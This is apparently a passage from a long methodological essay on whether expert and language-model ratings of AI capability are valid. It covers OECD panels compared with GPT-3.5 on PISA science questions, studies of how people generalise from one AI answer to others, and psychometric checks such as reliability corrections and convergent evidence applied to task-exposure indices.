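The usual check would select model A, even though model B never gives an unreasonable answer. A scores higher only because it resolves ambiguity the way most people do.

Guerdan and colleagues model human answers with the formula O = F(Eθ). θ gives the shares of people who find only yes, only no, or both answers reasonable. E describes how carelessness distorts these views, and F describes which answer people pick when they find both reasonable but may give only one. The published answers, O, don't determine θ, because a 50-50 split could mean that half of the people are sure of yes and half of no, or that everybody finds both reasonable and picks at random.

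To measure the effect, the researchers had five commercial models judge whether comments were toxic. The model they selected using the usual check performed as much as 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. The gap may be larger or smaller for ratings of AI than for toxicity.

Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option works equally well if the instructions define it as "both yes and no are reasonable". The OECD's "Maybe" meant 50 per cent confidence, so a rater who was sure that the answer depended on the task scope had no way to say so.

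The format of the answer can also change a model's ratings of AI. Henseke and colleagues had one of their models rate the tasks with both the original rubric, which requires a single label, and their own, which requires probabilities. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two different models that both gave probabilities. The original rubric also sets a higher bar for time saved, but raising the bar alone had barely changed the order.

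People and models tend to find the same items difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers repeat text classification tasks from 14 political science studies, and did the tasks themselves as the expert coders. The recent models agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The models agreed less, both with the experts and with one another, on texts that divided the experts. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

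A low agreement rate between a model and people may therefore mean that the items are ambiguous, so researchers should compare it with the agreement rate among the people themselves. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between models to find the items that people should review. For job tasks, people would review the ratings for supervisors and mixed occupations, where Yin's models differed most. This method would miss any task on which all the models make the same mistake.

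Their result is stronger evidence for replacing human coders of political texts than for replacing human raters of AI capabilities. Language models helped to draft the coding rules, which may have made the rules easier for models to apply, although the findings also held for three studies with the original rules. More basically, the coders had all the information they needed, since they could decide whether a speech mentions climate change as a security threat from the speech and the definition. Neither a person nor a model can tell from a task description whether AI can check an invoice, because that depends on how AI systems perform on invoices.

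## Do the judgements match what AI systems do when tested?

The OECD has checked its experts' ratings against a real system once, using 16 school science questions and the language model GPT-3.5. The experts' average ratings were right about whether GPT-3.5 could answer the question in 13 of the 16 cases. Someone who assumed it could answer every question would have been right in 12.

### The science study

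In 2022 the OECD asked two groups of computer scientists to rate AI on 20 science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. Staneva explains that the OECD wanted to know whether a large group of newcomers would give different ratings from a small panel that already knew the project. The questions cover topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. They are mostly text, though some include images, graphs or tables, and pupils choose or write their answers.

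The panel had 12 experts from the adult skills studies. They received the questions in advance, rated them online and then met online to discuss the results. For the larger group, the OECD contacted 189 people, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Respondents had a month to complete it and did not have contact with one another.

Both groups used the revised instructions from the second numeracy study, so they could assume the budget of a major commercial AI project. The OECD averaged their confidence that AI could answer each question:

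| Difficulty of question | Panel (12) | Online group (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The OECD judged the two sets of results to be similar and decided to keep working with small panels. Both groups became less confident as the questions got harder. But the online group was less confident at every level. On the hardest questions, its average was below 50 per cent and the other group's was just above, so the two groups would have given opposite answers if asked for a yes or no.

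The groups were also less independent than their sizes suggest. According to Baret and colleagues, the OECD's existing experts had recommended 119 of the 170 experienced computer scientists on the contact list. The other 19 people on the list were graduate students, who supplied 15 of the 33 responses.

### Sixteen questions and one model

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions, including 16 of the 20 that the experts had rated. Staneva compares the ratings with the results for GPT-3.5, which she dates to March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings. The model answered 12 of the 16 correctly, including every question at Levels 1 and 2. If a mean rating above 50 per cent counts as a yes, the comparison looks like this:

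| | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: yes | 11 | 2 |
| Experts: no | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right on 13 questions, or 81 per cent, against 75 per cent for always saying yes. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

chance agreement = (13/16 × 12/16) + (3/16 × 4/16) = 168/256 ≈ 0.66

kappa = (208/256 − 168/256) / (1 − 168/256) = 40/88 ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 0.45 suggests that the ratings contained some information about which questions GPT-3.5 would get wrong, but with so few questions, it could also be luck. If the experts had chosen their three "no" answers at random, they would have identified at least two of the model's four failures 14 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their hit rate runs from 57 to 93 per cent. If the experts' true hit rate were 81 per cent, and always saying yes were right 75 per cent of the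 time, researchers would need about 375 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the experts did better.

The experts' three misses were all close to the middle of the scale. Their average rating was 47 per cent for a question that GPT-3.5 solved, and 55 and 62 per cent for two that it didn't. Different raters might easily have reached different verdicts. If individual ratings of a question had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 33 ratings would have a standard error of about 5, so 47 and 55 would be hard to distinguish from 50. Staneva concludes that experts can correctly assess current AI even though they are uncertain about many things. The evidence for their uncertainty is good, but 16 questions are too few to show that their assessments are correct.

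The test was also narrower than the experts' question. The experts rated what a well-funded team could build with any current technique, but the researchers tested only GPT-3.5. A wrong answer from GPT-3.5 doesn't refute an expert's "yes", because another system might have succeeded, though a correct answer does count against a "no". Only the model's 12 correct answers therefore clearly show whether the experts were right, and the experts had said yes to 11 of them.

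GPT-4 is closer to what the instructions described, because a major commercial project released it in March 2023, within about a year of the ratings. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 66 per cent of a wider set of PISA science questions and GPT-4 solved 84 per cent. Some of the four questions that defeated GPT-3.5 were therefore probably within reach. That would turn some of the experts' wrong yeses into right ones, but it could also turn their right noes into wrong ones. (The same page dates GPT-3.5 to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the experts may not have had access to the version that the researchers tested.)

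GPT-3.5 may also have memorised some of the answers, because the questions came from the 2006 and 2015 rounds of PISA and the OECD had published them long before it commissioned the tests. Some of GPT-3.5's successes may therefore be weak evidence that it could handle new science questions.

The OECD's mathematics tests allow only a loose comparison between judgements and performance. In September 2022 its four specialists thought AI would probably pass the adult numeracy test within a year. Six months later, according to the OECD, GPT-4 correctly answered 40 per cent of a set of PISA mathematics tasks, while students averaged 51 per cent. The specialists may have been too optimistic, but their forecast had six months left to run and they had rated different questions.

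Predictions about a single named model avoid the problem of what a team might build. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built an online game in which players state how likely GPT-4 is to solve each of 28 problems, such as finding the best move in a chess position or drawing the American flag. The game scores them by log loss:

log loss = −ln(probability the player gave to what actually happened)

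Carlini's game scores players by log loss, where lower is better and a player who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.69. In the published results, the average loss was worse than this on 26 of the 28 problems, with a mean of about 1.40. But log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A player who gives a 0.1 per cent chance to what happens scores 6.9. If one player in five did this and the rest were perfect, the average would still be 1.38. The scores therefore show that some players were badly overconfident, but not that most would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. Carlini also invites readers to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the problems in the game may be harder to predict than everyday tasks.

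### Is what is hard for people hard for AI?

The OECD's experts became less confident as the science questions got harder for pupils, and GPT-3.5 also did worse on the harder ones. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could have predicted that pattern from PISA's difficulty levels by assuming that questions harder for pupils are also harder for AI. If that assumption holds generally, raters need little knowledge of AI to do reasonably well, but if not, those who rely on it will make similar mistakes and agree with one another.

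Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models are less accurate on items that people find harder. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks that involve rearranging information, and estimated the percentage of people who would fail each item. Accuracy fell as this percentage rose, and the correlation was high for all the models and tasks except the BLOOM models on addition.

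The models also made mistakes on very easy items. None of the LLaMA models reached 60 per cent accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items. Zhou and colleagues describe how users may see a model add 50-digit numbers and start using it as a calculator, only for it to fail at 3913 + 92. Difficulty for humans can therefore predict a model's average score on a group of items but is much less reliable for predicting whether the model will get a particular item right.

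Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, saw no significant relation between how hard people found a school mathematics problem and whether ChatGPT 3.5 solved it. They gave ChatGPT and a sample of people 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right and people 67 per cent. The result may differ from that of Zhou and colleagues because the TIMSS problems, all meant for schoolchildren, covered a narrower range of difficulty than additions of up to 100 digits.

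Studies of newer models also find a partial match. In *HUME* (2025), people and language models did the same text tasks in several languages. Across 19 combinations of task and language, human performance had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the models' average performance and 0.47 with GPT-5's. With only 19 data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.52 figure is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

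Some of the largest mismatches occur in word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 80 per cent of people found the words "illicit" and "loll", which both have doubled consonants, in puzzles where the models missed them 98 per cent of the time. The models were more similar to one another in which puzzles they found difficult than any of them was to people, though the paper notes that it measured the two kinds of similarity differently. If that holds for other tasks, a rater would do better to ask whether a similar model has succeeded than whether people find the task easy.

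A very capable model can also solve problems that people can't, so human inability to do a task is no longer a good reason to predict that such a model will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, collected three human judgements for each puzzle, and all three were wrong on 43 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of those 43. Aya Expanse 32B, a much weaker model, solved 18 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the puzzles that all three human judgements got right. The researchers inspected Sol's successes and found no single cause, but the model seemed better at producing and checking possible answers.

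Raters should also distinguish between questions that are hard for people and questions that people disagree about. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers. How much human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well models marked it. The paper suggests that people disagree when the marking rules are vague, while models have trouble with things like children's spelling. By contrast, Nakamura and colleagues found that models had more trouble with the political texts that human experts disagreed about, so the link between human disagreement and model performance seems to depend on the material.

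### What people infer from one answer

People often have to judge a system on a task they haven't seen it attempt. They might watch a chatbot solve a physics problem and conclude that it can also do algebra. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

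In an online survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. They knew the answers came from a language model but not which one. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

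In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed respondents more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the pair that did 81 per cent of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model being judged had answered the first question correctly was right 60 per cent of the time. BERT also predicted that people would react more to mistakes than to successes. For random pairs of questions, it put the chance that people would change their estimate at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

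These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but sees the second solve a hard problem and trusts it with everything. With 100 questions of each kind, the outcome is:

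| | Questions given to it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Better model | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The second model can do everything the first can, but its accuracy in use is 67 per cent instead of 100. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them using the score

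y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They divide the total by its maximum, so that a perfect judge of the model would score 1. Each α corresponds to a level of confidence, α / (1 + α), at which a person would start using the model. With α = 1 that level is 50 per cent, and with α = 99 it is 99 per cent. These are the scores for four of the eight models:

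| Model | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and worst at the 99 per cent level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences.

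However, the reversal at the 99 per cent level is very small. Nearly all the weight there falls on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt about those answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the average belief in its wrong answers was about 62 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca, a far weaker model. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain a gap of this size.

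Nobody chose any tasks in this comparison. The beliefs came from BERT imitating the survey respondents, and a person who required 99 per cent confidence before using a model would not use it at 62 per cent. The survey is good evidence of how people generalise, but the claim about GPT-4 needs a test with real choices and current models.

In a smaller comparison, Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict answers to school chemistry and logic questions without telling them whether a language model or another person had answered. People's confidence was a better guide to other people's answers than to the models'. This would make sense if people apply rules they learned about other people to machines.

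Dreyfuss and Raux tested that explanation directly by paying people for accurate predictions about the TIMSS problems. For every 10 points harder a problem was for people, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points when predicting a person's answer and by 3.2 points when predicting ChatGPT's. They knew that ChatGPT was different, but still relied on human difficulty, which was no use for predicting its answers. They also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. That reaction is sensible when judging a person, since someone who can't do easy problems usually can't do hard ones.

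Practice did not fully correct the habit. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to an AI and see the result each time. The success rates were:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. With ten of each, people would get 7.8 right on average and the AI 6.6, for a total of 14.4, compared with 13.2 if the AI did all 20. When the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it every problem, but only 15 per cent did when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Some participants had seen the AI beat people on hard problems and apparently assumed that it must beat them on easy ones too.

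People may expect too much consistency from AI in general. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which options GPT-4o would choose in a series of decisions, and their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. That experiment was about preferences, not capability, but the mistake is similar.

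The same habit can make people underrate a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but only the first is a mistake we can imagine a person making. The researchers chose pairs of answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Trust fell 75 per cent further after the stranger mistakes, and 39 per cent of the participants who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more human ones.

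A rater who remembers one absurd failure may therefore rate AI too low on unrelated tasks, while one who remembers a brilliant success may rate it too high on easy ones. Raters may also see fewer signs of failure from newer models. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that a question's difficulty helps to predict such errors, but people make poor use of it when they look for them.

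### Ratings and paid work

Tests of real work give a very different impression from exam questions. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then managed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The answer to "Can AI do this project?" therefore still depends heavily on which AI the rater has in mind.

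In 2023 the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* judged that language models, with additional software, could speed up 46 per cent of the tasks in the average occupation. The raters and the index measured different things, so comparing this figure with 2.5 per cent or 41.3 per cent does not show whether the raters were accurate.

The raters judged how much time AI would save a worker who can still fix its mistakes, whereas an agent succeeds on the index only if it delivers a finished project comparable to a professional's. An agent that does nine-tenths of a project well and ruins the rest may save a freelancer days of work and still fail on the index. The raters also considered every kind of occupation, including cooking and roofing, while the index covers only projects that people can do remotely.

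Failures also add up over the steps of a project, as they did in the occupational exams. With ten independent steps, the chance of success at each step that would produce the two results is

0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69 in October 2025

0.413^(1/10) ≈ 0.92 in November 2026

Real projects are more complicated, but in this example a rater who said in 2025 that AI could probably do each step would have been right. A fairly modest improvement on each step would then have raised the share of successful projects more than sixteenfold.

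A fair check needs ratings and tests of the same tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on a computer, comes fairly close. Two people estimated how long each task would take a skilled user, and five AI models then attempted it. The researchers called a task hard for AI if the models' average score was below 0.3 out of 1:

| Estimated time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that were hard for AI |
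|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The estimates predicted AI's failures reasonably well but its successes poorly. Predicting trouble with every task of more than two hours would have been right about three times in four, while predicting no serious trouble with the shortest tasks would have been right only 56 per cent of the time. The researchers put this down to the demands of reading and interacting with a screen, which people hardly notice.

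The time a person needs for a short software task barely predicts how difficult the task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily with time outside that range. An AI system that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is a much larger step.

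Nobody in these studies had to say whether AI would succeed, so their estimates of human time are not capability ratings. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study of job tasks, workers rated answers that a model had already produced. Those ratings measure the quality of the answers, not anyone's ability to predict it. To test raters' predictions on paid work, researchers could show them the brief and files for each freelance project, name the AI agent, and ask how likely its result is to match a professional's.

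Such a study would have revealed little in October 2025, because a rater could have been right about the best agent 97.5 per cent of the time by saying no to every project. For Claude Fable 5.2, the same strategy would be right 58.7 per cent of the time, so a rater would need to know which projects the agent can do to score much higher.

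## How is construct validity checked?

Most of the tasks people rate have no test to compare the ratings with, which is often why people are asked to rate them. Psychologists have the same problem with properties such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so they have developed several other ways to check what a measure captures.

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. As *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments* explains, the Standards recommend that testers state how they intend to interpret and use a score, identify the assumptions behind that interpretation, and gather evidence for or against them. The evidence falls into five kinds:

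| Kind of evidence | What to check for a capability rating |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the rated tasks cover the capability and nothing else |
| Response processes | Whether raters reach their answers by considering what AI can do |
| Internal structure | Whether the parts of a rating, and the answers of different raters, fit together as expected |
| Relations to other variables | Whether ratings rise and fall with test results and other measures |
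| Consequences | Whether using the ratings does harm that comes from errors in them |

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats all such evidence as bearing on one question, whether a particular interpretation of a score is justified. The same ratings can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, the OECD's numeracy ratings might be a good guide to what a well-funded team could build but not to what an employer could buy. Messick applies these principles to judgements and ratings as well as tests, and to the attributes of objects as well as people, so they also cover people's ratings of machines.

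Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, sets out the reasoning as a chain of claims that leads from a score to a decision. For AI's score of 66 per cent on the adult numeracy test, the chain might be:

1. A majority of yes votes means that the experts think AI can answer the question.
2. Another panel, or another set of similar questions, would produce about the same score.
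3. The score indicates how well AI would handle the numeracy that people use at work.
4. Governments should therefore change what schools teach.

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. The 2021 ratings gave little support to the second claim, because a single vote decided many of the questions. The third claim needs evidence that a machine able to answer the test questions can also do similar arithmetic in a job. That is a reasonable assumption about most adults, but it may not hold for machines.

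### The tasks and the raters' reasoning

According to Messick, a measure can be flawed because it leaves out part of its construct or because it also measures something irrelevant. For example, a test that uses only neatly typed travel forms leaves out the messy ones, and a numeracy test that requires clicking with a mouse also measures skill with a mouse.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* shows how even a large set of test items can leave out part of a construct. The researchers took 19,535 items from existing benchmarks to measure the capabilities of six AI systems, and had two language models rate from 0 to 5 how much of each capability an item required. Every item required some language ability, but 97 per cent required only level 1 or 2. The researchers grouped the capabilities into eight dimensions, and no item reached level 5 on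 any of them. The items therefore can't measure how well a system handles very demanding language. They are also mostly text, so they are a weak test of perception, long-term planning and the use of tools.

To study raters' reasoning, Messick suggests asking people how they reached an answer or having them think aloud as they work. The OECD similarly asked its experts to explain their ratings, and learned from their explanations that they had different task scopes in mind.

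Researchers can also have a language model justify its scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had one rate how easily developers could train AI to do 17,951 O\*NET tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it does well. The model wrote two or three sentences to justify each score before giving it. It also predicted which feature of the task would be the biggest obstacle to training, so that the researchers could look for cases where that wasn't the feature with the lowest score.

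The reasons a rater gives may not be the real ones, whether the rater is a person or a model, so changing the question is a stronger check than asking for reasons. Harding and Sharadin's method of changing relevant and irrelevant details would work on raters too. For example, cutting the preparation allowance from a year to a day should lower the rating of a task that needs special software, while changing the employer's name should make no difference.

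### Why agreement is not enough

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index also shows what evidence about internal structure looks like. Their model first decided whether a task requires a physical body. If so, the task scored zero. The model rated every other task from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily somebody could verify the result, how cheaply developers could simulate the setting, and how soon the system would learn whether it had done well. The index rescales the average:

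index = (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average of 7 would therefore score 67.

If the eight features reflect one underlying property, a task that scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises this tendency, with a usual maximum of 1. The index scored 0.919, which implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between the features.

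The high value could mean that the features reflect a single property. But the same model scored all eight together, so an overall assessment of each task might also have influenced every score. The scores for how easily a system can operate the necessary tools count against that explanation, because their correlations with the other seven were only −0.03 to 0.26. Using a separate model to score each feature would be a better test.

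*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who design assessments, lists agreement between raters as one example of evidence about internal structure. Even when agreement is high, researchers still have to collect the other four kinds of evidence.

Raters can agree and all be wrong, for instance if they all picture a chatbot when the researcher wants to know whether any machine can weld a joint. Adding more raters who make the same mistake would make the result seem more certain without making it more accurate.

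Raters can also disagree and all be right, as the four numeracy specialists of 2022 nearly did when they rated AI as of different dates. If five raters correctly say no to every task for existing systems, and five others correctly say yes to every task for systems a year later, only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree. That is 44 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if raters answered by tossing coins.

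Researchers who find low agreement should check which question each rater answered before concluding that the ratings are poor. If raters answered the same question and still disagree, some of them are wrong.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

If two measures capture the same property, they should correlate. Ratings of AI's numeracy, for example, should rise and fall with AI's scores on mathematics tests. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. They also look for discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't merely track something else. If the numeracy ratings correlated just as strongly with the number of words in each question, they might be measuring question length.

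The convergent evidence for the reinforcement-learning index appears to depend largely on tasks that require a body. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the index with β, the exposure measure from *GPTs are GPTs* that counts tasks needing extra software as half. Across 894 occupations, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.92, depending on which of three language models had rated the tasks for the index. It fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when they left out the tasks that require a body.

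Much of the apparent agreement was therefore about which work is physical. In the main version of the index, 44 per cent of tasks scored zero for this reason. The other 56 per cent averaged 52, and the standard deviation over all tasks was 28.9. Suppose a second measure had the same distribution of scores and gave zero to the same physical tasks, but scored all the other tasks at random. The correlation between the two would still be

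(0.56 × 0.44 × 52²) / 28.9² ≈ 0.80

The numerator is the variance from the difference between physical and other tasks, and the denominator is the total variance. The published correlations are for occupations instead of single tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with this figure. But the figure shows how strongly two measures can correlate when all they share is the distinction between physical and other tasks.

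Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the comparison with other versions of the exposure scores:

| Exposure measure | All tasks | Without physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α (model alone), labels from GPT-4 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| β (software counts half), labels from GPT-4 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| ζ (software counts fully), labels from GPT-4 | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| β, labels from people | 0.854 | −0.102 |

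The correlation with α hardly changes. It was never very high, because GPT-4 rated only a small share of tasks, physical or not, as ones where a language model alone would save enough time. The near-zero correlation with ζ is partly an artefact of tied scores. Without the physical tasks, 294 of the remaining 847 occupations have the maximum score of 1, so ζ can't rank them.

The two β rows differ mainly in who did the labelling. GPT-4's labels correlate with the index at 0.379 and people's labels at −0.102. For medical transcriptionists, GPT-4's labels give an exposure of 0.87 and people's labels give 0.23. The index also comes from a language model, so even GPT-4's modest correlation may partly reflect errors that language models share. The human labels may also be noisier, since the raters labelled broad activities more often than individual tasks.

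The low correlation doesn't show that the index or β is a bad measure. Leaving out physical tasks removes a large source of variation, which would lower the correlation between almost any two measures of this kind. The two are also meant to measure different things. Editors and writers score high on exposure and low on the index, because a language model can save them time but their work is hard to grade automatically. If the index measures something new, a low correlation is expected. It is a problem only for someone who cites the figure of 0.91 as proof that the two measure the same thing.

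Researchers should run the same check on any set of capability ratings, reporting how well the ratings match other measures within desk work as well as over the whole list. Almost every rater knows that a chatbot can't lay bricks, so a list with many physical tasks makes the raters look well informed.

### When exposure scores disagree

Older exposure scores often correlate only weakly, even when physical tasks are included. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from more than a decade of research. On average, one score explained 11.1 per cent of the variation in another, equivalent to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.33. The median was 6.8 per cent. The highest figure, 49.4 per cent, was for two scores from the same study by Michael Webb, who compared descriptions of job tasks with the wording of AI patents for one score and software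 patents for the other.

Some pairs had negative correlations. For example, Webb's software score tends to be higher for occupations that rank lower on Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's measure of computer use. This is plausible because Webb's score concerns the tasks that software could perform, while theirs concerns how much people use computers at work. A machine operator may rarely use a computer, even if software could take over the work.

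The comparison also included exposure to robots, how routine the work is, and the share of workers with a bachelor's degree. We would not expect all of these to measure the same thing, so including them lowers the average correlation. The results are therefore good evidence against treating "exposure to technology" as one property, but weaker evidence against any particular score.

Frank and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict unemployment. They used monthly records of people receiving unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020 and calculated

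unemployment risk = unemployed / (unemployed + employed)

for each broad group of occupations. Single scores predicted this risk poorly. A combination of scores explained a further 18 per cent of the variation after the researchers had allowed for education, skills, season and region. They infer that the scores capture different aspects of exposure.

This is weak evidence that any of the scores measures what AI can do, because unemployment also has many causes unrelated to technology. The data also end before ChatGPT came out. If scores for exposure to language models help to predict unemployment in 2015, they must be tracking some other feature of the jobs, so this is a useful discriminant check. The records distinguish only about two dozen groups of occupations, so a combination of several scores could predict unemployment partly by identifying the group.

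### Allowing for unreliable ratings

Two measures of the same property can have a low correlation simply because both are noisy. If researchers know how reliable each measure is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The square root is the highest correlation one would expect between the two measures even if they captured exactly the same thing.

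*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* includes an example. The researchers asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most for their work. They had recruited 85 through companies and 325 online, and wanted to know whether the two groups gave similar answers. To estimate reliability, they divided each group into random halves and compared the halves. For the importance of each capability across different activities, the reliability was 0.497 in the company group and 0.733 in the online group, which gives a ceiling of

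√(0.497 × 0.733) ≈ 0.603

The observed correlation between the groups was 0.620. Dividing it by the ceiling gives 1.03, which the researchers reduced to 1 because a true correlation can't be higher. The result can exceed 1 because the correlation and the reliabilities are all estimates. Without the correction for unreliability, a reader might have concluded from 0.620 that the groups saw their work quite differently.

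The corrected value is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed correlation was 0.508 to 0.732. Dividing both ends by 0.603 gives a corrected interval of 0.84 to 1.21, so the groups may agree perfectly or only closely. This interval still ignores the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

The two groups of workers may also overlook the same capabilities. Few employees chose spatial reasoning or metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and the researchers suspect that people use these capabilities without noticing. The employees also rated what their work requires, not what AI can do, so even a correlation of 1 between the two groups is not evidence about AI.

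Noise alone can't explain why exposure scores disagree. If every score in Frank and colleagues' comparison had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.33 only to 0.48. The reliabilities would have to be about 0.33 for the corrected correlation to reach 1. The correlation of 0.005 between the reinforcement-learning index and ζ would stay close to zero at any plausible reliability.

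The corrected correlation also depends on which kind of reliability is used in the formula. In Henseke and colleagues' study of British jobs, ratings had a reliability of 0.96 when the same model repeated them and 0.76 when a different company's model did. If two measures correlate at 0.60, the corrected value is 0.62 using the first figure and 0.79 using the second. The right choice is usually the reliability that includes differences between raters, because researchers want to know about the tasks, not how one model tends to rate them.

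The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both sets of ratings come from people who read the same newspaper articles, their shared mistakes raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

### Consequences of using the ratings

Messick counts the consequences of using a measure as part of the evidence about its validity, but he distinguishes harm caused by a flawed measurement from harm that follows an accurate one. Suppose a government closes a bookkeeping course because experts say that AI can keep books. If the experts are right, the students' loss is a policy issue. If the experts were thinking only of simple accounts, the loss comes from a flaw in their ratings.

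Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's comparison suggests who might lose out if a government relied on one index. Of the 93.7 million US jobs in their data for October 2022, 3.1 million were in occupations that score below the median on β but above it on the reinforcement-learning index, such as power plant operators and railway conductors. People in these occupations earned USD 75,798 on average, compared with USD 93,783 for everybody in the data. A retraining programme that selected occupations by β would miss these workers.

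We don't know whether that would be a mistake, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared their index with actual automation. To check, researchers would have to follow the occupations on which the two indices disagree and see which ones lose tasks to AI.

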